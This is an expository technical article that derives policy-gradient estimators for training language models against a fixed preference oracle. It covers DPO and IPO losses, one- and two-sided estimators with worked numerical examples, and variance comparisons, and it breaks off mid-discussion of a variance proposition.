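# Policy gradients from pairwise preferences: online sampling against a fixed preference oracle

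## Preference oracles, policies and sampling

Preference-based training adjusts a language model using comparisons between pairs of responses. A human or automatic judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and an optimiser then changes the model's parameters to make the winner more probable relative to the loser. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which came to wide attention with the release of ChatGPT. Preference-based training is appealing partly because relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. However, an optimiser needs a quantity to increase, and a comparison only ranks two texts. Much of the theory concerns how to derive that quantity from the ranking, and whether the two texts should come from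 the current model or from a stock of older examples.

### One training step

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the prompt x and the tokens so far. The product of these probabilities is π(y | x), the probability of the whole response y. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a distribution over actions. Here π is the policy, and each complete response is one action. The mathematics works separately for each prompt, so x can be omitted from the notation, leaving π(y), as in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024).

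Each step starts with a prompt from a dataset. The model samples two responses, y and y', independently from π. Both go to a preference oracle, which is anything that picks the better of two responses. The training program computes the log-probabilities of the two responses, combines them with the oracle's choice to estimate a gradient, and moves the parameters a small distance along it. The next step samples from the updated model. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this loop with a second language model as the oracle, which compares two new responses from the model in training at every iteration.

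The policy both generates the two texts and is what the step improves. Researchers usually treat the texts as given data and differentiate only their log-probabilities. Calandriello and colleagues mark this with a stop-gradient, which tells the software to hold the sampling distribution constant while it takes the derivative, even though that distribution equals the current policy.

### Probabilities, labels and kinds of oracle

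Write p(y ≻ y') for the probability that the oracle prefers y to y'. Ties aside, one of the two must win, so

p(y ≻ y') + p(y' ≻ y) = 1,

and a response has probability 1/2 of beating an identical copy of itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, define p as the mean of a 0/1 answer. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, say where the randomness comes from when the judges are people: p(y ≻ y') is the share of the rater population that prefers y, and a label is the verdict of one rater drawn from it.

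An oracle can return either the probability p(y ≻ y') or a single label, 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer y. A probability oracle returns 0.8 every time, while a label oracle returns 1 about 80% of the time and 0 otherwise. A single label of 1 therefore can't distinguish an 80% preference from a unanimous one. The label still equals the probability on average, which is enough for an unbiased gradient, though a noisier one.

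Four kinds of oracle are in common use, of which human labels are the oldest. According to *DxHF* (2025), a study of feedback interfaces, the most common way to collect human feedback for this kind of training is to ask annotators to choose between two texts, and they typically have to read both in full. This makes human labels slow and expensive to collect during training. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says a human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent.

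A learned preference model replaces the rater with a network that takes the prompt and both responses as one input and outputs an estimate of p(y ≻ y'). The design does not guarantee that the estimate obeys the identity above. Zhang and colleagues note that language models process text in order, so swapping the two responses can change the result, and that shuffling the order in the training data reduces this effect without removing it. A user can restore the identity by querying both orders and averaging the first output with one minus the second, which doubles the number of queries. The number of queries needed to compare all pairs among K responses also grows as K², which is a concern when there are many candidates. However, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences, including cyclic ones in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

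A reward model is more economical. It reads one response at a time and outputs a single score r(y), and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equivalently, the odds that y beats y' are e^(r(y) − r(y')). These odds depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. Developers fit r to labelled pairs by maximum likelihood, minimising the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser of each pair.

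The Bradley–Terry formula is a substantive assumption about preferences. If A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1 in each case, and the formula requires odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, a probability of about 0.94. Real judges' preferences may not follow this rule. The formula also rules out cycles, and if y always beats y', it requires an infinite score difference, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues stress.

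The remaining kind is a general-purpose language model acting as judge. Its prompt contains the user's question, the two responses and instructions on what to value. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation. It instructs the judge to give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie, and to disregard the order and length of the responses. Ties need a convention, and counting each as 1/2 preserves the identity. Earlier systems often read the verdict from the judge's probabilities for the tokens "A" and "B", which yields a probability answer. A judge that reasons first and then states a verdict yields a 0/1 label. Running it at sampling temperature zero, so that it always picks its most probable next token, reduces the variation between repeated queries. In the ideal case, p(y ≻ y') is then 0 or 1 for every pair.

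Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI data have low noise and high bias. Where this holds, the choice of oracle matters beyond its price, because collecting more labels averages out noise but does not correct a judge's systematic mistakes.

### What "fixed" means

An oracle is fixed if its answers for a given pair stay the same throughout training. A reward model with frozen weights qualifies, and so does a language-model judge with frozen weights and an unchanging prompt. A pool of human raters roughly qualifies if its membership and instructions do not change. For an oracle that returns labels, only the probability p(y ≻ y') has to stay the same, so two raters from the same pool may still disagree about a pair.

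The pairs can change even though the oracle is fixed. As the policy changes, it generates different responses, and the oracle has to compare texts that it would rarely have seen at the start. A fixed oracle is therefore a much weaker condition than a fixed dataset, and it can still be consistently wrong. Quantities computed from the oracle can also change. A policy's win rate is the average of p(y ≻ y') with y drawn from the policy and y' from some opponent, so it can change when either does, although p stays the same. A policy's win rate against itself is always exactly 1/2.

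The alternative to a fixed oracle is to update the judge during training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes one such scheme, in which a proxy reward model stands in for an expert. The expert periodically gives feedback on samples from the current policy, and a few of these judgments (two to six in the sweep) go into the proxy's grading prompt. The same pair of responses can therefore get a different answer after an update. In the Qwen3-8B experiments, after 350 optimisation steps and a fresh round of expert feedback, the proxy was generally still less well aligned with the expert than it had been at the start.

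### The KL penalty and the best policy under it

Training against any of these oracles usually includes a force in the other direction, which holds the policy near a reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ],

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With a reward r, the objective is

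J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. (Several of the papers write τ for β.) Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing a collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

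or, leaving out the normalising constant, π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). The proof takes one substitution. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into J cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π = π*.

The best policy is thus the reference policy with its probabilities tilted towards high reward, and a smaller β makes the tilt steeper. If two responses are equally likely under π_ref and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy produces the better one about 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. A response that π_ref can never produce keeps probability zero whatever its reward. The formula is hard to use directly because Z is a sum over all possible responses, and Rafailov and colleagues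 note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation, so the policy is trained with gradients instead.

The same result covers objectives without a reward model. If the aim is a high win rate against a fixed distribution μ of opposing responses, the average preference p(y ≻ μ) = E_{y'∼μ}[p(y ≻ y')] replaces r(y), and the optimum becomes π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/β).

### The DPO and IPO losses

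Two widely used losses come from running these formulas backwards. Both act on the log-ratio margin of a pair,

h(y, y') = log[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] − log[ π(y')/π_ref(y') ],

which measures how far training has shifted the policy towards y and away from y', relative to where the reference stood. At the start of training, when π = π_ref, every margin is zero.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from the paper by Rafailov and colleagues, begins with the expression for the reward above. In the difference r(y) − r(y') the awkward term β log Z cancels, so at the optimum r(y) − r(y') = β h(y, y'). Inserting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives p(y ≻ y') = σ(β h(y, y')), a statement about preferences in which the reward no longer appears. Maximum likelihood on pairs of winners and losers then yields

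L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β h(y_w, y_l) ) ].

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), due to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, starts from the win-rate objective instead and makes no use of Bradley–Terry. Its loss is a squared error:

L_IPO = E[ ( h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β) )² ].

Each comparison pulls the margin towards the target 1/(2β). With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so the policy should favour the winner over the loser about 148 times as strongly as the reference did. The factor 1/2 comes from counting every pair in both orders. In the derivation, the target margin is 1/β when the label is 1 and 0 when it is 0, and a single margin that has to fit both targets settles at their midpoint. Some texts, including the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), write the loss as (βh − 1/2)², which is the version above multiplied by β². The minimum is the same,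 but the gradient is scaled by β².

Both formulas assume each pair has a label. If the oracle supplies a probability instead, the loss for a pair is the average of the losses under the two possible labels, weighted by p(y ≻ y') and 1 − p(y ≻ y'). Neither formula specifies where the pairs come from.

### Online and offline, on-policy and off-policy

In their original form, both losses use offline data, a fixed set of labeled pairs collected before training. In the DPO recipe, the responses come from π_ref and human raters label them. Rafailov and colleagues note that in practice people would rather reuse a public dataset, whose responses another model may have written. They then suggest first fitting π_ref to the winning responses, to narrow the gap between π_ref and the model that wrote them. In online sampling, the model generates new pairs during training and the oracle labels them as they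 arrive.

"On-policy" is a stricter term than "online". A pair is on-policy if it comes from exactly the policy that the current update will change, and off-policy otherwise. Offline data are off-policy, except perhaps at the first step, when the model may still be the one that generated them. Online data can be either. For instance, pairs deliberately sampled from a mixture of the current policy and π_ref are online but off-policy. Usage in the field is looser. Lambert reports that developers have described a fixed dataset as "on-policy" because some of its responses came from the model they were about to train.

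The most common borderline case is a batch that is a few updates old. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) call online, on-policy training the dominant paradigm but computationally inefficient, because generation and learning alternate. They run the two at the same time, so the model learns from responses generated by a slightly earlier version of itself. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) labels this arrangement "online-but-off-policy". The training system in *DORA* (2026) numbers successive versions of the policy and accepts a sample only if the version that generated it is at most K behind the current one, so setting K = 0 recovers on-policy sampling.

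How much the delay matters depends on its length. In *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025), training with on-policy losses was stable when the sampling machines received new model weights every one to four steps. A standard correction for old samples is to weight each one by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when samples are stale after long delays, a few of these weights become so large that a handful of responses dominate the update. Their modified method stayed stable with samples up to 128 steps old. These asynchronous systems mostly learn from rewards rather than comparisons, but samples become stale in the same way in both cases.

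Even training described as on-policy may not be strictly so in practice. Lambert points out that the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients use different numerical routines, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same response even with identical parameters.

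## From one comparison to a policy gradient

A policy gradient is the derivative of an objective with respect to the model's parameters θ, so the choice of objective comes before any derivation. Comparisons make three objectives available. In each of them y comes from the policy being trained, written π_θ where its dependence on θ matters:

- expected reward, E[ r(y) ];
- win rate against a fixed opponent μ, E[ p(y ≻ y') ] with y' drawn from μ;
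- win rate against a frozen copy of the policy, E[ p(y ≻ y') ] with y' drawn from π̄, which equals π_θ at the moment of the update but counts as a constant when differentiating.

### Reward, a fixed opponent or a frozen copy

A win rate depends only on p, so it does not need a reward model, unlike expected reward, the objective of standard RLHF. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that the win rate against a reference policy is well defined without assuming a Bradley–Terry model, provided that the data determine p for the pairs that arise.

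Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that the win rate is the more basic quantity. They propose that a score for a policy based only on comparisons should meet two conditions. It should rise with p(y ≻ y') when the policy and its opponent each always give one fixed response, and it should weight each prompt and response by how often it occurs. They prove that the only scores that meet both conditions are averages of a strictly increasing function of p(y ≻ y'). The win rate is the simplest of these. Expected reward also qualifies if Bradley–Terry holds, because the log-odds of p(y ≻ y') are then r(y) − r(y'), and their average is the policy's expected reward minus a constant, the opponent's expected reward.

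If Bradley–Terry holds and the policy is free to put all its probability on one response, the objectives agree, since the response with the highest reward also has the best win rate against every opponent. They can disagree when the policy is restricted. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2, and whose preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Suppose the policy must produce the first response twice as often as the second. The mixture (2/3, 1/3, 0) then has the highest expected reward, about 0.73 against 0.69 for always giving the third response. However, the third response beats that mixture with probability 50/99, slightly more than half. Munos and colleagues point out that a KL penalty can impose a soft version of such a restriction, so the disagreement can arise in ordinary regularised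 training.

Random rewards can also make win rate and mean reward disagree about which policy is best, as *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves. Suppose one response always earns 1, and another earns 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The first wins 60% of comparisons, but the second earns four times as much on average. Which response is better depends on what the rewards represent, and can't be determined from comparisons alone.

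How much the choice matters in practice is less clear. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) compared two ways of training image generators with the same reward model, using either its raw scores or win rates calculated by comparing the scores of every pair of images in a group. Training on raw scores pushed the images towards a dark style that the reward model happened to favour, and using win rates substantially reduced this drift. A plausible reason is that a win rate cannot exceed 1, so an extreme score adds little extra reward. However, Zhang and Ranganath found that the success of the optimisation predicted performance better than design choices that change the objective's solution. The two findings are compatible, because replacing scores with win rates also changes the size of each update, and therefore the course of the optimisation.

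In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025), the fixed opponent is a single ground-truth answer for each prompt, and training maximises the probability of beating it. When the policy already beats that answer 99% of the time, it can gain at most one percentage point, so the prompt contributes little to the gradient. The paper presents this as an advantage because it discourages over-optimisation on prompts the policy already handles well. However, it also means that the policy eventually stops learning from a weak opponent. Using a frozen copy of the policy as the fixed opponent avoids this, because the copy is exactly as strong as the policy at the start of each update. The objective then changes at every step, and the later discussion of cyclic preferences and Nash equilibria covers where this process ends up.

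### Why one side must be frozen

The phrase "frozen copy" hides a trap. A natural way to set up the training would be to sample y and y' from π_θ, write down the win rate

W(θ) = Σ_{y,y'} π_θ(y) π_θ(y') p(y ≻ y'),

and differentiate it. But every pair appears in this sum in both orders with the same weight, and p(y ≻ y') + p(y' ≻ y) = 1. The sum is therefore 1/2 for every θ. A perfect policy and a useless one both score 1/2 against themselves, and the gradient is exactly zero.

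Freezing one copy of the policy removes the problem. The frozen copy supplies y', and the derivative measures how the win rate would change if only the policy that supplies y moved. At the moment of the update, the win rate is still 1/2, but its derivative is generally not zero. A small enough step along it produces a policy that beats its predecessor more than half the time. Munos and colleagues apply a stop-gradient to the opponent for this reason, and *Ordinal Credit Assignment* proves that the expected update of its comparison-based method is the gradient against a frozen copy.

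### The one-sided estimator

Take any opponent μ that counts as constant, whether a fixed distribution or a frozen copy, and write p(y ≻ μ) for the average of p(y ≻ y') over y' drawn from μ. The objective is

W_μ(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) p(y ≻ μ).

Only π_θ(y) depends on θ, so

∇W_μ = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y) p(y ≻ μ).

The sum runs over every possible response, and no program can compute it. The chain rule gives ∇log π = ∇π/π, so ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over samples:

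∇W_μ = Σ_y π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y) p(y ≻ μ) = E_{y∼π_θ}[ ∇log π_θ(y) p(y ≻ μ) ].

The vector ∇log π_θ(y) is the score function, the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. A program computes it by backpropagating through the log-probability of a sampled response. The program doesn't need to differentiate the oracle, so the oracle can be a person or a language model accessed through an API.

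The remaining average, p(y ≻ μ), also cannot be computed exactly, but a single opposing response y' drawn from μ is enough to estimate it. Since y' is independent of y, the mean of p(y ≻ y') for a given y is p(y ≻ μ), so ∇log π(y) p(y ≻ y') has the same mean as ∇log π(y) p(y ≻ μ).

This version has an awkward feature. The weight p(y ≻ y') is never negative, so the update makes every sampled response more likely, even one that loses badly. On average this does no harm, because probabilities sum to 1 and losing responses get smaller increases than winning ones. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline. For any constant c,

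E[ c ∇log π(y) ] = c Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y) = c Σ_y ∇π(y) = c ∇1 = 0,

so subtracting c from the weight leaves the mean gradient unchanged. With c = 1/2 the result is the one-sided estimator,

g₁ = ∇log π(y) ( p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 ).

The update now raises the probability of responses that are more likely to win than to lose, and lowers it for those more likely to lose. The baseline is meant to reduce variance, which is measured in a later section.

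The baseline is 1/2 because that is the preference between a response and an identical copy, and also the average win rate of a policy against its own frozen copy. In training on rewards, the corresponding baseline is the average reward for the prompt, which *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) calls the prompt value. A program has to learn this value or estimate it from a group of samples, whereas the average win rate against a frozen copy is known in advance and needs no second network. Against a fixed opponent, a baseline of 1/2 still leaves the estimator unbiased, but the policy's average win rate rises above 1/2 as the policy improves, so the baseline no longer matches the average.

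By the same argument, the baseline can depend on the prompt and even on the opposing response y', because y' is independent of y. It generally can't depend on y, because it would then no longer factor out of the sum.

### A single label instead of a probability

With an oracle that returns a 0/1 label z, the estimator becomes

∇log π(y) ( z − 1/2 ),

which raises log π(y) with weight 1/2 after a win and lowers it with weight 1/2 after a loss. For a given pair the mean of z is p(y ≻ y'), and z enters the formula linearly, so the mean of the whole expression is the same as before. Munos and colleagues make this substitution for training directly on human judgments. They note that it requires no preference model and so avoids the bias of an inaccurate one, but that people have to be available as soon as the model has produced the two responses.

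One label per pair is enough for an unbiased estimate of the win-rate gradient because the gradient is linear in the preference probability p. Under Bradley–Terry, the difference in reward is log[p/(1 − p)], and replacing p with a label of 1 or 0 gives plus or minus infinity. Using this formula to get to expected reward therefore requires many labels for the same pair, or a reward model that pools information across pairs.

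### Where the KL penalty enters

With the penalty included, the objective is W_μ(θ) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). The policy appears twice in the divergence, as the distribution that supplies the samples and inside the logarithm, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇KL = Σ_y ∇π(y) log[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] + Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y).

The second sum is zero by the identity used for the baseline. Rewriting the first as an average yields

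∇KL = E[ ∇log π(y) log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ],

and the full one-sided estimator becomes

∇log π(y) ( p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − β log[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] ).

The penalty acts like a deduction from the preference. With β = 0.1 and p(y ≻ y') = 0.8, the weight is 0.3 when π = π_ref. It falls to zero once the policy produces y about 20 times as often as the reference, because 0.1 × log 20 is about 0.3. The same deduction appears in reward-based training, where *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) writes the weight as r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

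In code, the log-ratio log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] has to multiply the score function ∇log π(y) as a constant weight. Averaging the log-ratio over sampled responses and differentiating that average automatically gives the wrong gradient. With the samples held constant, the derivative of each term is ∇log π(y), which has mean zero, so the penalty does not, on average, pull the policy towards the reference.

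The score function and the log-ratio of a response are both sums with one term per token. Munos and colleagues describe a standard refinement, which multiplies each token's score only by the penalty terms for that token and later ones. The earlier terms were fixed when the model chose the token, so they act as a baseline, and leaving them out doesn't change the mean of the gradient estimate.

### The two-sided estimator

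The one-sided estimator uses y' to judge y and then discards it, although the oracle's answer is just as informative about y'. When the opponent is a frozen copy, both responses come from the same distribution, so they can exchange roles. Exchanging them in g₁ gives

∇log π(y') ( p(y' ≻ y) − 1/2 ) = −∇log π(y') ( p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 ),

where the minus sign comes from p(y' ≻ y) = 1 − p(y ≻ y'). This has the same mean as g₁. The average of the two is the two-sided estimator,

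g₂ = ½ ( ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y') ) ( p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 ).

Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and still requires only one oracle query. A label can replace p here too.

The minus sign between the score functions distinguishes this estimator from the trap described earlier. Differentiating both copies of the policy in W(θ) by the product rule gives the same expression with a plus sign and without the factor ½. The contributions from y and y' then have opposite means, so they cancel on average. With a minus sign they reinforce each other, and the factor ½ corrects for counting the same gradient twice. Both versions send gradients through both responses, so a sign error in the code can turn a working update into pure noise.

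Swapping the roles of y and y' is valid only if both come from the same distribution. If y' comes from a fixed opponent, such as a reference answer, the one-sided form still gives the correct gradient for the win rate against that opponent, but the two-sided form generally does not.

Calandriello and colleagues write both forms with the KL penalty and show that their means agree. Each uses the weight

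p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − β h(y, y'),

in which h is the log-ratio margin of the IPO and DPO losses. In the one-sided form, the part of h that belongs to y' is merely a baseline. In the two-sided form it also supplies the penalty for y', since the score function of y' now appears as well.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, reached a two-sided gradient from expected reward by a similar route. They begin with E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ] and subtract the policy's average reward as a baseline. Estimating that average from a second sample y' turns the weight into r(y) − r(y'), and exchanging the two responses and averaging gives

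½ ( ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y') ) ( r(y) − r(y') ).

Subtracting one response's reward from the other's cancels the arbitrary constant in a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores. Wu and colleagues point out that this constant can affect proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual optimiser in RLHF, so PPO can produce different policies from two reward models that encode the same preferences. When a batch was sampled from a slightly older policy π_old, their formula multiplies the estimate by the standard correction weight for each response, for a combined factor of π(y)π(y') / (π_old(y)π_old(y')).

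The updates for expected reward and win rate differ in how they weight each pair. If Δ = r(y) − r(y'), the expected-reward weight is Δ, and the win-rate weight under Bradley–Terry is σ(Δ) − 1/2. When Δ is small, the win-rate weight is close to Δ/4, so the updates point the same way and differ only in scale. When Δ is 10, the expected-reward weight is 10, but the win-rate weight is just under 1/2. Rare pairs with very large score gaps can therefore dominate an update for expected reward but not one for the win rate.

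### A worked example

Suppose there are only two responses, a and b. The policy is a softmax over logits z_a and z_b, so π(a) = e^{z_a}/(e^{z_a} + e^{z_b}). Currently π(a) = 0.3 and π(b) = 0.7. The oracle prefers a with probability p(a ≻ b) = 0.8, and there is no KL term.

Against a frozen copy of the policy, a wins with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.71, and b wins with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41. Raising z_a shifts probability from b to a at the rate π(a)π(b) = 0.21, so the exact derivative of the win rate with respect to z_a is 0.21 × (0.71 − 0.41) = 0.063.

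For the estimators, the z_a component of the score function is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for response a and −0.3 for response b. Four ordered pairs can occur:

| y, y' | Probability | p(y ≻ y') − ½ | One-sided estimate | Two-sided estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| b, a | 0.21 | −0.3 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| b, b | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one-sided mean is 0.21 × 0.21 + 0.21 × 0.09 = 0.063. The two-sided mean is 0.42 × 0.15 = 0.063. Both match the exact gradient, but only the one-sided estimate depends on which response came first.

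Leaving out the baseline changes every row of the table but not the mean. The four one-sided estimates become 0.35, 0.56, −0.06 and −0.15, and their probability-weighted average is still 0.063. With the baseline and 0/1 labels, the pair a, b gives a one-sided estimate of +0.35 in 80% of cases and −0.35 in the rest, which averages to the 0.21 in the table. Differentiating both copies of the policy would add −0.063 from the opponent's side, making the total zero.

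A gradient step of size 1 raises z_a by 0.063 and lowers z_b by the same amount, which moves π(a) from 0.300 to about 0.327. The new policy beats the old one with probability 0.508.

With only two responses, the example cannot show how the choice of opponent affects the gradient. The win rate of a exceeds that of b by 0.3 against any mixture of a and b, so a fixed opponent would give the same 0.063. Expected reward has a larger derivative. Under Bradley–Terry the reward gap is log 4, about 1.39, so the derivative is 0.21 × 1.39, or about 0.29.

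### Comparing perturbed policies instead

An older family of methods also derives gradients from comparisons, but it relies on varying the parameters rather than the sampled responses, and it uses no score function. It changes the parameters slightly in a random direction, compares the outputs of the changed and unchanged versions, and uses the result to judge whether that direction is an improvement.

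Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, developed such a method for search engines. Users rarely rate a page of results, but an engine can interleave two rankings and infer from the clicks which one a user prefers. A search engine with parameter vector w learns as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u of length 1.
2. Compare the current engine w with a challenger w + δu, where δ is a small distance.
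3. If the challenger wins, move w a distance γ along u. Otherwise leave it where it is.

A single win or loss gives little information about one direction, but averaging over random directions gives a gradient. Yue and Joachims show that the mean of (d/δ) z u, where d is the number of parameters and z is 1 if the challenger wins and 0 otherwise, equals the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the challenger's win probability. Ignoring the losses introduces no bias because the random directions average to zero, and so does any constant multiple of u. A baseline drops out of the score-function estimator for the same reason. The current engine also serves as the frozen copy, since only the challenger's parameters vary.

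They bound the regret, which is the total margin by which users would prefer the best possible engine to the ones compared. If quality is a smooth, concave function of the parameters and determines the preference probabilities through a suitable S-shaped function such as σ, regret over T comparisons grows no faster than T^{3/4}, so the average regret per comparison tends to zero. In simulations with 50 parameters, they also tested a related method that uses the preference probability instead of a single outcome. The two methods performed very similarly, and on some problems the outcome-only method did better than a version that used the raw probability.

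Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, apply the idea to policies that generate whole sequences of actions. "Zeroth-order" means that the method only compares the objective at different points and never uses its derivative. Each update samples N pairs of sequences, one from the current policy and one from the perturbed policy, and asks M people to compare each pair. The share who prefer the perturbed policy's sequence estimates p. The method trims this share away from 0 and 1, then converts it into a reward difference with the inverse of the preference formula (the log-odds, under Bradley–Terry). It averages these differences over the N pairs and multiplies the result by (d/δ)u.

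Its target is therefore expected reward, and it needs several judgments per pair because of the conversion to log-odds. The log-odds of an estimated share do not, on average, equal the log-odds of the true share, so a finite M leaves a bias. Raters see only the sequences, so with a KL penalty the program has to estimate the penalty for each policy separately and subtract the difference.

The price is dependence on the number of parameters. Zhang and Ying bound the expected squared length of the gradient after T updates by a constant times

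Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N,

where H is the length of a sequence. Keeping the last two terms at the same size when d doubles takes roughly 16 times as many judgments per pair and 8 times as many pairs. This is only an upper bound, and actual training may need far less, but for a model with billions of parameters it offers no useful assurance. A variant that perturbs only a few randomly chosen parameters at a time uses less memory and has the same bound.

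In the two-response example, raising z_a by 0.1 moves π(a) from 0.300 to 0.321, and the perturbed policy then beats the original with probability 0.506. A single label is therefore almost a coin toss, and it gives information only about the one direction the program tried. A score-function estimator instead uses comparisons between a and b, where the oracle prefers a with probability 0.8, and backpropagation turns each label into an update for every parameter at once.

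Perturbation methods are useful where backpropagation is unavailable, as with a search engine whose ranking has no log-probability to differentiate. Zhang and Ying also target tasks in which the environment responds randomly to the policy's actions. The formula behind DPO does not carry over to such tasks, and in their experiments in random environments the new methods did better than both DPO and PPO. Ordinary text generation has no such randomness in the environment, and backpropagation is available.

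## Variance: pairs, noisy labels and larger groups

The estimators derived so far have the same average, so the choice between them depends mostly on noise. A noisier estimator needs more sampled responses and more oracle answers to estimate the gradient direction equally accurately. We can compute the noise exactly in the two-response example.

### Five estimates of the same gradient

In that example π(a) = 0.3, p(a ≻ b) = 0.8, and the true gradient with respect to z_a is 0.063. The variance of an unbiased estimator is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, and the second quantity is always 0.063² = 0.0040 here. The mean squares come from squaring the earlier estimates for the four ordered pairs and weighting them by probability:

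- One-sided, nothing subtracted: 0.09 × 0.35² + 0.21 × 0.56² + 0.21 × 0.06² + 0.49 × 0.15² = 0.0887.
- One-sided, ½ subtracted: 0.21 × 0.21² + 0.21 × 0.09² = 0.0110.
- Two-sided: 0.42 × 0.15² = 0.0095.
- One-sided with 0/1 labels, ½ subtracted: every weight is +½ or −½, so the mean square is a quarter of the average squared score, ¼ × 0.21 = 0.0525.
- Two-sided with 0/1 labels: 0.42 × 0.25² = 0.0263. Identical responses contribute nothing, because their score functions cancel.

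Averaging over n independent pairs divides the variance by n. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs needed to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient.

| Estimator | Oracle's answer | Variance | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, nothing subtracted | probability | 0.0847 | 2,130 |
| One-sided, ½ subtracted | probability | 0.0070 | 180 |
| Two-sided | probability | 0.0055 | 140 |
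| One-sided, ½ subtracted | 0/1 label | 0.0485 | 1,220 |
| Two-sided | 0/1 label | 0.0223 | 560 |

Subtracting ½ reduces the variance by a factor of 12, by far the largest change, and requires no extra samples. Replacing probabilities with labels multiplies the two-sided variance by about four, to 0.0223. Of this, 0.0055 comes from the random choice of pair. The remaining 0.0168 is label noise, which is the product of the chance of a mixed pair (0.42), the squared half-difference of the scores (0.25) and the variance of a label (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16).

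Asking a second rater to label the same pair halves only the variance from label noise, bringing the total to 0.0139, whereas labeling a new pair instead halves the total variance, to 0.0111. Repeated labels are therefore worth buying only when responses cost a lot to generate compared with a label.

### Why the two-sided form never does worse

Write s(y) for the score function ∇log π(y), and f(y, y') for the weight that multiplies it, p(y ≻ y') − ½. The two-sided estimate averages the one-sided estimate over the two equally likely orders of a pair. This removes the part of the noise that depends only on which response came first, and averaging over a coin toss can't increase variance. The saving is

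Var(g₁) − Var(g₂) = ¼ E[ f² ‖s(y) + s(y')‖² ],

where the variance of a vector means the sum over its components. In the example this is ¼ × 0.42 × 0.3² × 0.4² = 0.0015, the gap between 0.0070 and 0.0055. If π(a) were ½, the two scores would be ½ and −½, their sum would be zero, and there would be no saving. The formula also holds with a KL penalty, because the extra term −βh changes sign when the responses swap places, just as p − ½ does.

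Calandriello and colleagues give a more cautious result. Their Proposition D.1 states that the two-sided estimate has no more variance than the one-sided one if

E[ s(y)·s(y') f² ] ≥ 0.

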